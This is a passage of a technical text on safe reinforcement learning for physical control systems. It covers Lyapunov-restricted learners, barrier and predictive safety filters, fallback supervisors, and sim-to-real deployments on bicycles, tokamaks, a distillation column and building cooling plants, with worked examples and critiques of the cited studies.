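On the one-state plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), every gain between 0.3 and 2.1 shrinks the deviation by at least 10 percent per step. A learner restricted to these gains therefore brings a deviation of 1 below 0.01 within 44 steps, even if it picks a new gain at random each time.

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general method. They proved that if every available action lowers a Lyapunov function L by at least Δ, the plant reaches its target region within L/Δ steps, rounded up. This holds however the learner chooses actions and however often it switches between them, so it applies from the first trial.

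Perkins and Barto tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from hanging and balance upright. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so it built up energy over several swings. They used the energy the pendulum still needed as the Lyapunov function and designed two controllers that always add energy, one with full torque and one with half. Once a second, the learner chose which controller to apply. Three other learners had weaker restrictions. The table gives times in seconds, from 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials each.

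| What the learner could choose | Mean of first 10 learning trials | Longest learning trial | Mean of final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-adding controllers | 25.4 | 34.6 | 21.0 |
| The same two, or constant torque either way | 35.8 | 80.9 | 19.8 |
| Constant torque only, switched off at the right energy | 62.1 | 171 | 19.5 |
| Constant torque or a balancing controller, with no switch-off | 317 | over 900 | 18.7 |

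A fixed strategy of adding energy at full torque took 24.8 seconds to reach the goal. The fully restricted learner was almost that fast from the start and ended up 15 percent faster. It was the only learner that reached the goal in every test. The least restricted learner failed half the time in the first ten tests of each run, with exploration switched off.

The restriction reduced final speed by about 12 percent. When the pendulum is about to turn around, it moves slowly and gains little energy from a push. A faster strategy briefly pushes against the motion to turn the pendulum around sooner, but the rule forbids this because it lowers the pendulum's energy.

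The guarantee that the pendulum balances is less robust than the guarantee that it reaches the right energy. A frictionless pendulum comes to rest at the top only if it has exactly the right energy. With slightly too little it falls back, and with slightly too much it goes over. The simulation removed small excesses of around 0.0001. A real pendulum would need a balancing controller at the top.

On a simulated robot arm with three joints, Perkins and Barto built the restricted actions from ordinary controllers. Each action applied its own controller as long as that controller lowered the Lyapunov function fast enough, and otherwise switched to one guaranteed to lower it. The unrestricted learner's final cost was 11 percent lower, at 284 compared with 320. But its highest cost in a single test was 244,510, about a hundred times the restricted learner's highest of 2,412.

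These designs require a Lyapunov function and a good model of the plant. Vernade and colleagues point out that constructing a Lyapunov function is hard. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that an engineer who knows the dynamics could train in simulation, where safety during learning doesn't matter. They suggest looking for one function that works for a class of plants, so that the learner can adapt to the particular plant it controls, but they leave this as a conjecture.

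In an earlier report, *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000) gave the learner more freedom. An unrestricted learner controlled the plant on most steps, and a stable controller took over on the rest, which were chosen at random. They proved that the plant eventually reaches its target with probability 1. This type of learner had the best final performance of all their learners and was about 6 percent faster than the fixed controller.

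"Eventually" can be a very long time. The proof relies on the stable controller getting enough steps in a row to bring the plant to its target by itself. If it has a 1 percent chance of acting at each step and needs 20 steps in a row, the chance in any given stretch of 20 steps is 10⁻⁴⁰. In practice, the learner has to bring the plant to the target. The proof also assumes that the plant can't leave a region where the Lyapunov function is bounded, which excludes plants whose state can grow without limit. On the one-state plant, if the learner doubles the deviation on half of the steps and the stable controller shrinks it by 10 percent on the others, the deviation grows by about 34 percent per step on average.

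### Safe regions learned from data

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) object that it is often unclear where an engineer would find several safe policies for a learner to switch between. Their method starts with a single controller that works only near the set point, and enlarges the region in which the plant is safe as it collects data.

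It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and also estimates how wrong the prediction might be. The estimated error is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. For each state x on a grid, the algorithm checks whether the Lyapunov function v must fall even if the model is as wrong as it could plausibly be:

v(μ(x)) + L β σ(x) < v(x) − margin

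Here μ(x) is the predicted next state under the current policy, σ(x) is the model's uncertainty, β sets how cautious the bound is, and L is the steepest slope of v. The margin covers the states between grid points. The safe region is the largest set of the form v(x) ≤ c in which every grid point passes the test. Within this region, the learner takes measurements where the model's uncertainty is greatest, provided the next state is also sure to lie in the region.

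Suppose the one-state plant has an unknown extra term g(x), which changes by at most 2 when x changes by 1. A trusted controller covers deviations up to 1, and a measurement at x = 1 shows that g is zero there. At x = 1.5, g can then be at most 1 in size. If the actuator is strong enough to cancel the known growth, the next deviation is at most 1, so the deviation shrinks. The same argument works for every x below 2. A measurement just below 2 could then extend the region almost to 4, if g turned out to be zero there too. (The negative side needs its own measurements.)

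Data can't extend the region beyond the deviations the actuator can correct. If the actuator can push by at most 1 and g is zero everywhere, no controller can bring the plant back from a deviation above 5.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, every region the algorithm identifies as safe is safe and no measurement takes the plant out of that region. They assume that the plant responds smoothly and without random disturbances, and that the model's error bounds are correct. They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum whose starting model had too low a mass and no friction. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements the safe region had grown and a neural network policy performed much better than the starting policy.

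Berkenkamp and colleagues used weaker bounds in the experiment than in the proof, setting β to 2 because the theoretical value was too cautious for efficient learning. This gives high confidence that the bound holds at any one state, but not that it holds at every state at once, and one wrong bound can be enough to let the plant leave the safe region. The absence of falls is only modest evidence of safety. Even if the 50 measurements had been independent trials, a failure rate of up to about 6 percent per measurement would still be plausible.

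They also used the policy's estimated long-run cost as the Lyapunov function. This cost was discounted, so it can rise along the path of a stable loop, as explained earlier. That does little harm here, since the algorithm checks the decrease at every grid point and a poor function only makes the certified region smaller. The size of the grid is a bigger obstacle. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum's two state variables need 10,000 checks, while a machine with six variables would need a trillion.

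### Control barrier functions

If the only aim is to keep the plant within limits, a weaker condition is enough. An engineer describes the safe set by a function h that is positive inside it, zero at its edge and negative outside. A safety filter then permits only control signals for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − a) h(state),

where a is between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, it can't be negative at the next step, so a plant that starts inside the set stays there. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the set has at least one control signal that meets the condition and that the actuator can deliver.

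The filter leaves the learner's proposal alone if it meets the condition. Otherwise it finds the permitted signal closest to the proposal:

minimise ½(u − u_proposed)², subject to the condition on h.

According to *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), restricting the learner's actions often means solving a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, when the plant is known and the control signal enters its equations linearly.

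Suppose the one-state plant must keep its deviation between −1 and 1. With h(x) = 1 − |x| and a = 0.5, each step may use at most half of the remaining distance to the limit, so at x = 0.8 the next deviation may be at most 0.9. If the learner proposes an action of 0, the deviation would grow to 0.96, so the filter applies −0.06 instead. The filter leaves a proposed action of −0.5 unchanged because it would bring the deviation to 0.46.

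The filter's prediction depends on its model. If the plant really grows by 30 percent per step and the learner keeps proposing an action of zero, the filter lets the deviation rise to 1.25. A robust version lowers the limit on the predicted deviation by the largest possible prediction error. The growth rate is wrong by 0.1, so the prediction is wrong by at most 0.1 inside the set. Lowering the limit by 0.1 therefore keeps the real deviation at or below 1.

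Some limits apply to quantities that do not respond immediately to the control signal. For Kretchmar's mass on a spring, the next position depends only on the present position and velocity, so the present control signal cannot change it. A filter that looked only one step ahead would detect the coming violation too late to prevent it. High-order barrier functions address this by also accounting for how fast the plant is approaching the limit.

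### Predictive filters and backup plans

The function h is difficult to choose when the actuator is weak. If the actuator on the one-state plant can push by at most 0.1, the largest deviation it can keep from growing is 0.5. A plant at x = 0.59 is well within the limit of 1, but the actuator cannot keep it there. Even with full opposing force, the deviation grows to 0.608 at the next step and passes 1 after ten steps.

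*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) defines an action as safe only if some policy could keep the plant within its limits from then on. A predictive safety filter tests this by simulating the learner's action followed by short sequences of further control signals. It accepts the action if one of these sequences keeps the plant within its limits and brings it to a terminal set, where a known controller can hold it indefinitely. If no such sequence exists, the filter substitutes the action closest to the learner's that has one.

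At x = 0.45, for example, the learner might propose a push of 0.05, which would take the weak plant to 0.59, where no backup plan exists. The filter instead applies −0.04, which takes the plant to 0.5, the largest x at which the actuator can hold it.

If the filter finds no new plan, it continues with the previous one, which ends where the known controller takes over. With an accurate model and a valid terminal set, a plant that starts with a feasible plan therefore always has one. The filter must solve an optimisation problem at every time step, and a model error can invalidate the plan unless the filter allows for it.

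*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) used such a filter while a learner chose the curvature of a drifting vehicle's path. Early in training, the filter heavily changed the learner's choices, but the vehicle still strayed far enough sideways to end the episodes early. Later, the learner needed fewer corrections and the episodes lasted longer. Training converged faster with the filter than without it. The early episodes show that a filter can keep a vehicle within its physical limits without keeping it on its path.

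### Oscillation inside the safe set

A plant can always satisfy a safety filter without being stable. With the barrier filter described above (a = 0.5 and limits at −1 and 1), suppose the learner applies a gain of 2.5 to the one-state plant. Unfiltered, each step would multiply the deviation by −1.3, and the plant would diverge. The filter starts to intervene when the deviation reaches about 0.63, and from then on it allows each swing to halve the remaining distance to the edge. The plant stays within the limits but ends up jumping between almost −1 and almost 1 at every step, in a limit cycle as large as the safe set permits.

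A learner that always proposes zero does little better. The deviation rises slowly to the edge and stays there because the filter applies −0.2 at every step.

Oscillation inside the safe set can damage some plants. A tank's level can fluctuate without harm as long as the tank doesn't overflow, but a motor that reverses at every time step will soon wear out. Shrinking the safe set until any oscillation inside it is harmless would leave the learner little room to explore.

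The engineer could also make the filter require every deviation to shrink. If each must shrink by at least 5 percent, the learner with a gain of 2.5 produces an oscillation that dies away. This is Perkins and Barto's rule, applied as a correction to the learner's proposed actions. It requires a Lyapunov function instead of a barrier function, and it rules out useful moves such as pushing against the pendulum's swing.

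### Falling back on a trusted controller

A fallback controller needs less knowledge of the plant. The learner runs the plant until a monitor detects trouble, and then a trusted controller takes over. In *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021) used this method to tune PID controllers, which are PI controllers with a third term that responds to the error's rate of change. The learner chose the controller's settings and kept them for a 200-second episode. A supervisor added up the squared tracking error during the episode. If the total passed a threshold, a baseline PID controller took over for the rest of the episode, and the learner received a poor score.

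In a simulation of a slow process whose output doesn't react to the control signal for the first 10 seconds, learners with three settings to tune found good controllers within 2,000 episodes, both with and without the supervisor. Episode scores fell as low as −40 without the supervisor but never below −20 with it. The worst episode oscillated without the supervisor and settled with it.

Lakhani and colleagues also report that every implemented setting was in the stable region, but this follows largely from their definitions. They define implemented settings as those in use at the end of the episode, so when the supervisor intervenes, the baseline's settings replace the learner's in the count. They also classified settings as unstable using the error threshold that triggers the supervisor, together with an overshoot. The plots therefore show that the switch worked as programmed, but not how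 long the plant ran under unstable settings.

That time could be long. The paper's threshold is 15, but the printed formula sums the squared errors, and with a target of 7.5 the first error alone would contribute 56. Elsewhere the paper calls the score a mean squared error, so the sum is presumably divided by the 200 time steps, which makes the threshold equivalent to a sum of 3,000. If the output starts at zero, errors during the 10-second delay add about 600 to the sum whatever the controller does. An oscillation between 0 and 15 would then take about 85 seconds to add the remaining 2,400. Even after the switch, the old controller's signals keep reaching the process for another 10 seconds.

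The state at handover matters most on plants that can run away, where even a finite threshold can be too high to protect the plant. Suppose the one-state plant starts at 1, its actuator can push by at most 1, and the learner does nothing. With a threshold of 50 on the sum of squared deviations, the monitor reacts at a deviation of 4.3, and a baseline controller can bring the plant back. With a threshold of 100, it reacts at 6.2, which is beyond the recoverable limit of 5, and the plant diverges even with the actuator pushing back at full force.

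The paper's stability proof does not cover this difference. It assumes that the baseline controller makes the output decay exponentially from any starting point within some distance ε of the set point. Because the threshold is finite, the output is bounded at the moment of the switch, and the proof concludes from this that the output will decay. But it never shows that the bound is within ε. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow for the general nonlinear plant in the paper, though the gap is harmless for a linear plant with an unlimited actuator, where a stabilising baseline works from any state. The proof also describes the plant by its present output alone, which leaves out the delay and the PID controller's memory.

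The simulated process was an easy test for the supervisor because it is stable by itself. With the control signal limited to between −20 and 100, its output can't leave the range from −6 to 30. The simulation therefore didn't test the supervisor on a plant whose output could grow without limit.

The baseline controller also has to suit the plant as it is now. After training, Lakhani and colleagues gradually raised the process gain from 0.3 to 0.5. The learner adapted, while the fixed baseline performed worst. A frequency-response calculation with their published settings suggests that the baseline becomes unstable at a process gain of about 0.38, or somewhat lower if the one-second sampling is included, so by the end of the test a fallback to the baseline would not have stabilised the process. An engineer who expects the plant to change should first check the baseline over the whole range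 of expected changes.

### Limits that hold only on average

Many algorithms described as safe instead limit the expected cost of failures. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses constrained Markov decision processes, in which the learner maximises its reward while keeping an expected total cost below a limit. If an episode has a cost of 1 when the machine breaks and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.01 permits one breakage per hundred episodes on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one breakage in 500 episodes is 99 percent.

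Such a limit suits costs that add up, like energy use or wear. It is poorly suited to a limit that the plant must never cross, because many safe episodes can offset one disastrous one. Chow and colleagues also use a Lyapunov function, but they use it to control the expected cost, which does not ensure that the plant stays stable.

The theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues also allows for failure, but the permitted probability covers the entire training run. If an engineer sets it to 1 percent and the assumptions hold, the chance of any failure during training is at most 1 percent, however many episodes there are.

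Penalties in the reward offer weaker protection than either. They discourage unsafe behaviour after the learner has experienced it, though the final policy may well respect the limits. Lakhani and colleagues chose a supervisor because a penalty cannot guarantee that the settings tried during learning stay within the stable region.

### Learners that rely on their filter

By correcting the learner's mistakes, a filter can remove the reason to learn from them. The learner that always proposes zero on the one-state plant leaves all the control to the filter. If its reward penalises only the control signals it proposes, always proposing zero is the best policy.

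A correction also hides differences between proposals. At x = 0.8, the barrier filter turns proposals of 0 and 0.5 into the same control signal of −0.06. The plant responds identically, so the learner cannot tell from the result that 0 was closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* distinguishes between treating the filter as part of the plant during training and treating it as the last stage of the learner's policy. On this plant neither choice helps by itself, because a small change in either proposal has no effect on the control signal.

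In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the learner chooses both a control signal and how long to hold it, and a run-time filter, called a shield, overrides unsafe choices. In one pendulum variant with a fixed holding time, the shield overrode the learner on 80.6 percent of steps, and the combination performed no better than a standard LQR controller. Even a good score would have been weak evidence about the learned policy, because the shield intervened so often. The shield was more useful in the full version, where policies trained with it kept to a smaller region with higher rewards and needed between 1.27 and 1.84 times fewer control updates per episode than those trained without it. A reward based on a Lyapunov function could not replace the shield.

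The simplest way to handle a learner's dependence on the filter is to leave the filter in place after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that this need not reduce performance. If the filter is perfect and intervenes only when it must, a learner trained with it converges to the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, also treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. Its learner experiences the consequences of being overridden and learns strategies that avoid overrides.

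A perfect filter is a strong assumption, though. The barrier filter with a = 0.5 intervenes earlier than necessary, which rules out some safe policies. A filter that intervenes too late allows unsafe ones, which the learner may find and exploit.

*CBF-RL* (2025) tries to make the learner less dependent on the filter. It filters actions during training and also penalises the learner when the filter has to correct one. One term of the reward is exp(−d²/σ²) − 1, where d is the size of the correction and σ sets the scale. A correction of size σ lowers the reward by 0.63, and one of 3σ lowers it by almost 1, the maximum. The penalty therefore gives clear guidance when a proposed action is nearly safe, but when the action is far from safe, a slight improvement barely changes the reward. The designer has to choose σ large enough for the mistakes that the learner makes at the beginning of training.

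For complex robots, researchers now often train the filter as well. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, a learned critic estimates whether an action is safe. The filter takes a fixed number of gradient steps to look for an approved action near the proposed one, and uses a learned fallback policy if it finds none. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter for systems with many state variables, alongside a policy whose reward contains no safety term. The argument for separating them is that a single policy trained for both aims receives conflicting updates.

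A learned filter lacks the guarantee that made filters attractive. FAITH includes a proof about an ideal filter but states that the proof does not guarantee the safety of the deployed controller, because the trained filter only approximates the ideal one. FAITH also keeps earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe experiences in its training data so that the filter does not forget them. Some system must enter unsafe states to produce this data, and if that system is the real plant, the filter can't protect the plant from the failures used to train the filter.

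## Training in simulation and learning on the real plant

The failures a learner learns from can also take place in a simulator, where they break nothing. The engineer trains the policy there, freezes its weights and installs only the finished controller on the plant. Unstable intermediate policies still occur, but the plant never runs under them, and a controller whose weights no longer change cannot drift. The remaining danger is that a controller that is stable in the simulator may be unstable on the plant. (The worked examples in this section are again not from the works cited.)

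### A bicycle trained in software

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *CycleRL* on a riderless bicycle that balances by steering. The learned policy had to keep the bicycle upright by itself, whereas Persson and colleagues' bicycle had a fixed controller underneath the learner.

The controller was trained with PPO on 16,384 copies of a model bicycle running at once in a physics simulator. It chose 50 actions per second. An episode ended after 64 seconds, or earlier if the bicycle leaned more than 45 degrees. Average episode length rose steadily during training, so the bicycle must have fallen often under the early policies. Those policies also produced larger and more abrupt actions than later ones did. Across ten random seeds, training settled after about 700 million steps. That is 162 days of riding, which the simulator can produce in about 17 minutes at its stated speed.

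Liu and colleagues varied the simulated bicycle because no single model would have matched the real one exactly. The simulated bicycle's mass ranged from 15 to 45 kilograms, its centre of mass from 0.5 to 0.8 metres above the ground, and its tyre friction from 0.5 to 1.2. They also varied the strength of the actuators, the sensor noise, and the speed and lean at the start of each episode. The real bicycle weighs 25 kilograms and has its centre of mass at 0.65 metres, both well inside the simulated ranges.

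The sensors do not measure the mass, so one policy has to work for the whole range of masses. Randomisation does not guarantee this, because the learner maximises its average reward and, as in Song and colleagues' peg task, the best average can come from a policy that is unstable on a few of the plants.

Liu and colleagues compared training variations only in simulation, so it is also hard to tell which ones the real bicycle needed. A policy trained without any randomisation stayed upright in 99.99 percent of runs in the ideal simulator, slightly more than the 99.90 percent of the fully randomised policy, but its heading error was 5.16 degrees instead of 1.15. Varying only the commanded speed and heading cut that error to 1.72 degrees, so most of the improvement came from practising turns and less from varying the bicycle itself.

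The last policy saved during training is not always the best one to install, as the peg task showed. An engineer should therefore test several saved policies with exploration switched off, in longer runs than those used in training. The chosen policy then needs another test on new cases, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

Liu and colleagues tested their policy in 10,000 simulated runs, then changed one condition at a time. A run counted as a success if the lean stayed below 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

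| Condition in simulation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Flat ground, no sensor noise | 99.90% |
| Target speeds of 1 to 3 m/s | 99.49% |
| Sensor noise of 20% | 96.38% |
| Slope | 92.05% |
| 10% of sensor data missing | 90.84% |
| Rough pavement | 88.47% |
| Target speeds of 3 to 5 m/s | 86.21% |
| Gravel | 85.87% |
| Gentle steps | 76.60% |

Although the policy had been trained at speeds up to 5 metres per second, about one run in seven failed at the higher speeds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to fast, sharp turns, the limit of 50 actions per second, and a simulator that models fast motion poorly. They changed one condition at a time, so the table has no results for combinations such as a fast ride on gravel with a noisy sensor.

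Liu and colleagues then installed the policy on the real bicycle without further training. It rode on asphalt, gravel, grass and ramps, and its longest ride lasted more than half an hour. The failure rate rose fiftyfold, from 0.1 percent in simulation to 5 percent on the real bicycle, though the paper presents the result as a success rate 0.95 times the simulated one. The largest lean from which the bicycle could reliably recover fell from 27.8 to 20.1 degrees, and the lowest speed at which it could stay up rose from 1.05 to 1.33 metres per second. The paper does not give the number of hardware trials. If there were 20, with one fall, the true success rate could plausibly be from 75 to over 99 percent.

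The hardware comparison excludes conventional controllers because they failed to stabilise the real bicycle. The researchers had tuned them only in simulation, whereas an engineer would normally adjust them on the machine. The comparison supports training over a range of bicycles, but it does not show that a riderless bicycle needs a learned controller, since Persson and colleagues kept theirs upright with a fixed one.

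### What a simulator leaves out

Randomisation covers only the simulator errors that the engineer anticipated. Suppose a simulator of the one-state plant leaves out a delay of one time step. With a gain of 1.2, the simulated deviation vanishes in one step. If the engineer varies the growth factor between 0.7 and 1.7, the deviation still at least halves at every step. On the real plant, the control signal responds to the deviation from one step earlier, so only gains between 0.2 and 1 are stable. At a gain of 1.2, the plant oscillates, and the oscillations grow by about 9.5 percent per step. More simulated runs would not have revealed this instability, because none of them included the delay.

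A simulator can also produce effects that do not exist on the real plant. Rudin, Kolvenbach and colleagues (2021), in *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity*, trained a four-legged robot to turn itself in mid-air by swinging its legs. In one of the two simulators they compared, numerical errors made the robot turn the wrong way and keep turning after its feet had stopped, although its angular momentum should have been zero. A policy trained there could have learned to depend on rotation that no real robot can produce. The researchers chose the other simulator, although training in it could take up to ten times as long.

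Limits on the installed controller reduce the harm from remaining errors. Rudin and colleagues capped the motor torques, stopped the motors from accelerating any joint beyond a set speed, and clipped sensor readings so that a corrupted measurement could not cause an extreme response. They could change these limits without retraining. Such limits protect the motors and joints, but they do not stabilize an unstable loop.

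### Short takeovers on tokamaks

Tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold a hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, are among the most demanding real plants to run under frozen policies. A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better, but its position is unstable, and a plasma that escapes control can put severe loads on the structure.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, entirely in simulation. One network set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times per second. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator. In each episode, the simulator drew new values for properties such as the plasma's pressure and resistance, within ranges taken from earlier experiments. It also included sensor noise, delays and offsets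 in the power supplies.

The researchers ended an episode or lowered the reward when the plasma entered conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate, so the policy learned to avoid those conditions. They also penalised coil currents near zero because of a fault in the power supplies, which can get stuck at zero when the current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. The policy learned to use a higher voltage when taking the current through zero.

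Before installation, they removed the random exploration and checked that the network always finished its calculation within the available 50 microseconds. A conventional controller formed the plasma and held it until the learned policy took over, at 0.087 seconds in the basic test. The policy then held the plasma's shape to within about 0.75 centimetres on average until the test ended at 1 second. Its training episodes had started from plasma states reconstructed at the planned handover time.

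In another experiment, the vertical instability had a growth rate of more than 1.4 kilohertz. If that means 1,400 per second, as it usually does, a displacement grows by about 15 percent between control updates, slightly less than on the one-state plant. The policies needed no tuning on the tokamak. But Degrave and colleagues leave robustness analysis to future work, so the evidence is a set of successful experiments without a stability proof.

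*Magnetic control* left some steady errors. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reduced them by changing the network and the training, and again validated the results on TCV. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that policies for another tokamak reached their targets from the first discharge (a single run of the machine) without further tuning. It also found that control quality appeared to depend strongly on how well the simulator reproduced changes inside the plasma.

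*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment from August 2026 in which the plant moved away from its model. The team trained a policy to hold the plasma at the right height. Training took only 100,000 steps, which is 10 seconds of plasma at 10,000 updates per second, in episodes of at most 50 milliseconds.

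Checking the simulator against recordings revealed large errors. With the same conventional controller in both, the simulation resembled the experiment only after the simulated position signal was multiplied by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for another, and sensor noise was added. Without these corrections, the simulated controller tended to lose control of the second discharge, although the real plasma had only oscillated. Multiplying the position signal multiplies the loop gain by the same factor, so a controller that would become unstable at twice its intended gain could pass in the uncorrected simulator and fail on the machine.

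The frozen policy controlled the real plasma in more than ten discharges, but only during short windows. In one discharge, it was in control from 550 to 750 milliseconds. The plasma stayed close to the target height for the first 100 milliseconds. Then the plasma current began to fall, as planned, and the height drifted and oscillated more and more under the same policy. Xing and colleagues attribute the drift and oscillation to the mismatch between the changed plasma and the model.

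In seven discharges, the researchers compared the last 100 milliseconds under the conventional controller with the first 100 under the learned one. The average error was usually between 1 and 5 millimetres for both, and the learned controller used less voltage every time. The conventional controller always ran first, and the comparison excluded the period of falling current. The results therefore support the claim that the learned controller needs less control effort in steady conditions, but they do not show how the two would compare while the plasma changes.

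### A distillation column under a learned controller

Kretchmar could only simulate his distillation column, but since 2022 a reinforcement learning system has controlled part of a real one. It sets two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Existing control systems could not keep the liquid level steady while saving steam, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand.

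Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, brought it to the plant in stages. According to the petroleum-industry magazine JPT, Yokogawa ran an experiment on a training system in 2019 and another on a simulator of a whole plant in April 2020. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the later steps. The learner first trained on a simulator of the plant. Operators then typed its proposed valve settings into the control system, so a person saw every setting before it reached the column. The controller set the valves directly only after that step.

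Yokogawa (2022) announced that the controller had run the column for 35 consecutive days. Operators repeatedly phoned a manager during the run to ask whether they could switch it off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant had separate safety equipment, and staff could return to the normal control system. A revised version went into service in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced its official adoption a year later, and the company says the controller now runs routinely and has cut steam use by 40 percent.

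Yokogawa calls the model self-learning, but in the steps it describes, the model learns in the simulator and is revised between versions. All these accounts come from the companies involved or repeat their announcements. They include no record of rejected settings and no comparison with other controllers under the same conditions. The long service does show that a frozen controller trained this way can run a column, at least for holding a liquid level.

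### Cooling systems that learned from day to day

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller that learned from the real plants because there was no accurate simulator. It controlled the machinery that chills water for air conditioning at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose settings such as water temperatures and flow rates, and the building's existing controllers applied them.

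Ten neural networks predicted how each possible choice would affect energy use and 24 measurements that had to stay within limits. BCOOLER discarded choices likely to break a limit, using a wider margin where the networks' predictions differed more. It then picked the choice with the lowest predicted energy use 95 percent of the time, and otherwise tried a promising one whose effect was less certain. The networks stayed fixed while the plant ran. Each day, the system retrained them on all the data collected so far, which made it a slow form of policy iteration with one new controller per day.

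A daily schedule leaves ample time for the effects of one controller to fade before the next takes over, and for people to test the new one. Early models predicted energy use accurately, but their predictions did not depend on the control settings at all. The old rule-based controller had rarely varied many of its settings, so its records contained little information about the effects of changing them. Ordinary accuracy tests did not detect the problem.

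Luo and colleagues therefore wrote tests based on what engineers knew about the equipment. For example, they changed a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit in the model and checked whether predicted energy use changed by the right amount. The combined results of many such tests became the main factor in deciding whether to install a model. They also found that training only on BCOOLER's own data worked better for some relationships, even though the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

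An operator had to flip a switch before the plant accepted BCOOLER's settings. Control returned to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, and either company could switch BCOOLER off. BCOOLER and the old controller alternated daily for three months at each site. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at one site and about 13 percent less at the other, and kept within the limits about as often as the old controller. The comparison left out the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not be counted as the other's. Any disturbance caused by the handover itself would fall in those hours, so the comparison would not include it.

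*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this work as two live field experiments, not a broad rollout. It does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm resembles the one used in the data centres, which is some evidence that the earlier system also used reinforcement learning.

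### Learning by falling

Researchers have trained small robots entirely on the hardware, but time is often an obstacle. Rudin and colleagues' jumping robot needed 150 million training steps over 150,000 episodes. A desktop computer ran these in six hours, but at the robot's 100 actions per second they would take 17 days of uninterrupted jumping. Many episodes would end in a crash, and someone would have to put the robot back each time. Rudin and colleagues therefore judged training on the robot impractical.

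Algorithms that need less data made it possible for robots to learn to walk on real hardware. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Smith, Kostrikov and Levine taught a four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes on real ground. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues trained a robot that started on its back to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without anyone resetting it. Their algorithm fitted a model to the robot's experience and did much of its training inside that model. When they then pushed the robot, it adapted within ten minutes.

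Transient instability still occurs in these runs. The robot falls under its early policies, but the experiment works because a fall has only minor consequences. The robot is light, nobody is standing under it, and once it has learned to stand up again, recovering from a fall becomes part of the task. Learning on a bicycle is harder because a bicycle can't get back up after it falls.

The time needed to reset the plant after each failure is enough to rule out this kind of learning on most industrial plants. Suppose a learner needs 100 failures before it controls the plant well. If a robot takes a minute to get up, recovering from those failures takes less than two hours. If a distillation column takes a day to produce saleable product again after an upset, the plant loses more than three months of production, even if nothing breaks. A column may also hold flammable material under pressure,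 so an upset can endanger people nearby. An aircraft may be impossible to reset after a failure, as the loss of the X-15-3 and its pilot showed.

Tokamaks fall in between. Of 251 recent discharges on EXL-50U, 95 ended in a sudden loss of the plasma under the existing controls, and most of these began when the plasma lost its vertical position. An operator who already accepts that rate can let a new controller run for a fifth of a second, but still has good reason to refuse a learner that needs thousands of failures, because each failure can put stress on the machine's structure.

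### Training again after installation

A frozen controller cannot adapt when the plant wears or its operating conditions change, as the falling plasma current on EXL-50U showed. Continuing to train on the plant can let the controller adapt, but it also brings back transient instability. The new updates can overshoot or follow wrong value estimates, as they did in the simulator, and the real plant has to run under the updated controller.

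The critic needs care because it learned its estimates in the simulator. Suppose the one-state plant again has a delay that the simulator left out, so only gains between 0.2 and 1 are stable. The engineer installs a cautious gain of 0.8, which works, and lets training continue with a cost of x² + 0.1u². The critic's estimates still put the best gain at 1.10, so the actor raises the gain towards that value. The plant becomes unstable when the gain passes 1, and at 1.10 the deviation grows by 5 percent per step. Data from the real plant would eventually correct the critic's estimates, but only after the oscillation had begun. Training the critic on plant data while the actor is frozen would reduce this risk.

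Data from the real plant may not contain enough information for a safe update, because a good controller keeps the plant near its set point. Degrave and colleagues considered further training on data from the TCV tokamak but doubted that the existing records were varied enough, especially for plasma shapes that nobody had yet produced. Collecting data on those shapes requires a controller that can already hold them.

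An engineer can also keep the installed controller fixed, train its successor on a separate computer, and install the successor only after it passes the tests. Yokogawa revised its controller this way between operating periods, and Luo and colleagues did so daily. The plant's controller then changes occasionally, at planned times, instead of with every training update. Each change still carries some risk, because a test on recorded data cannot show how the plant would respond to actions absent from the recordings.

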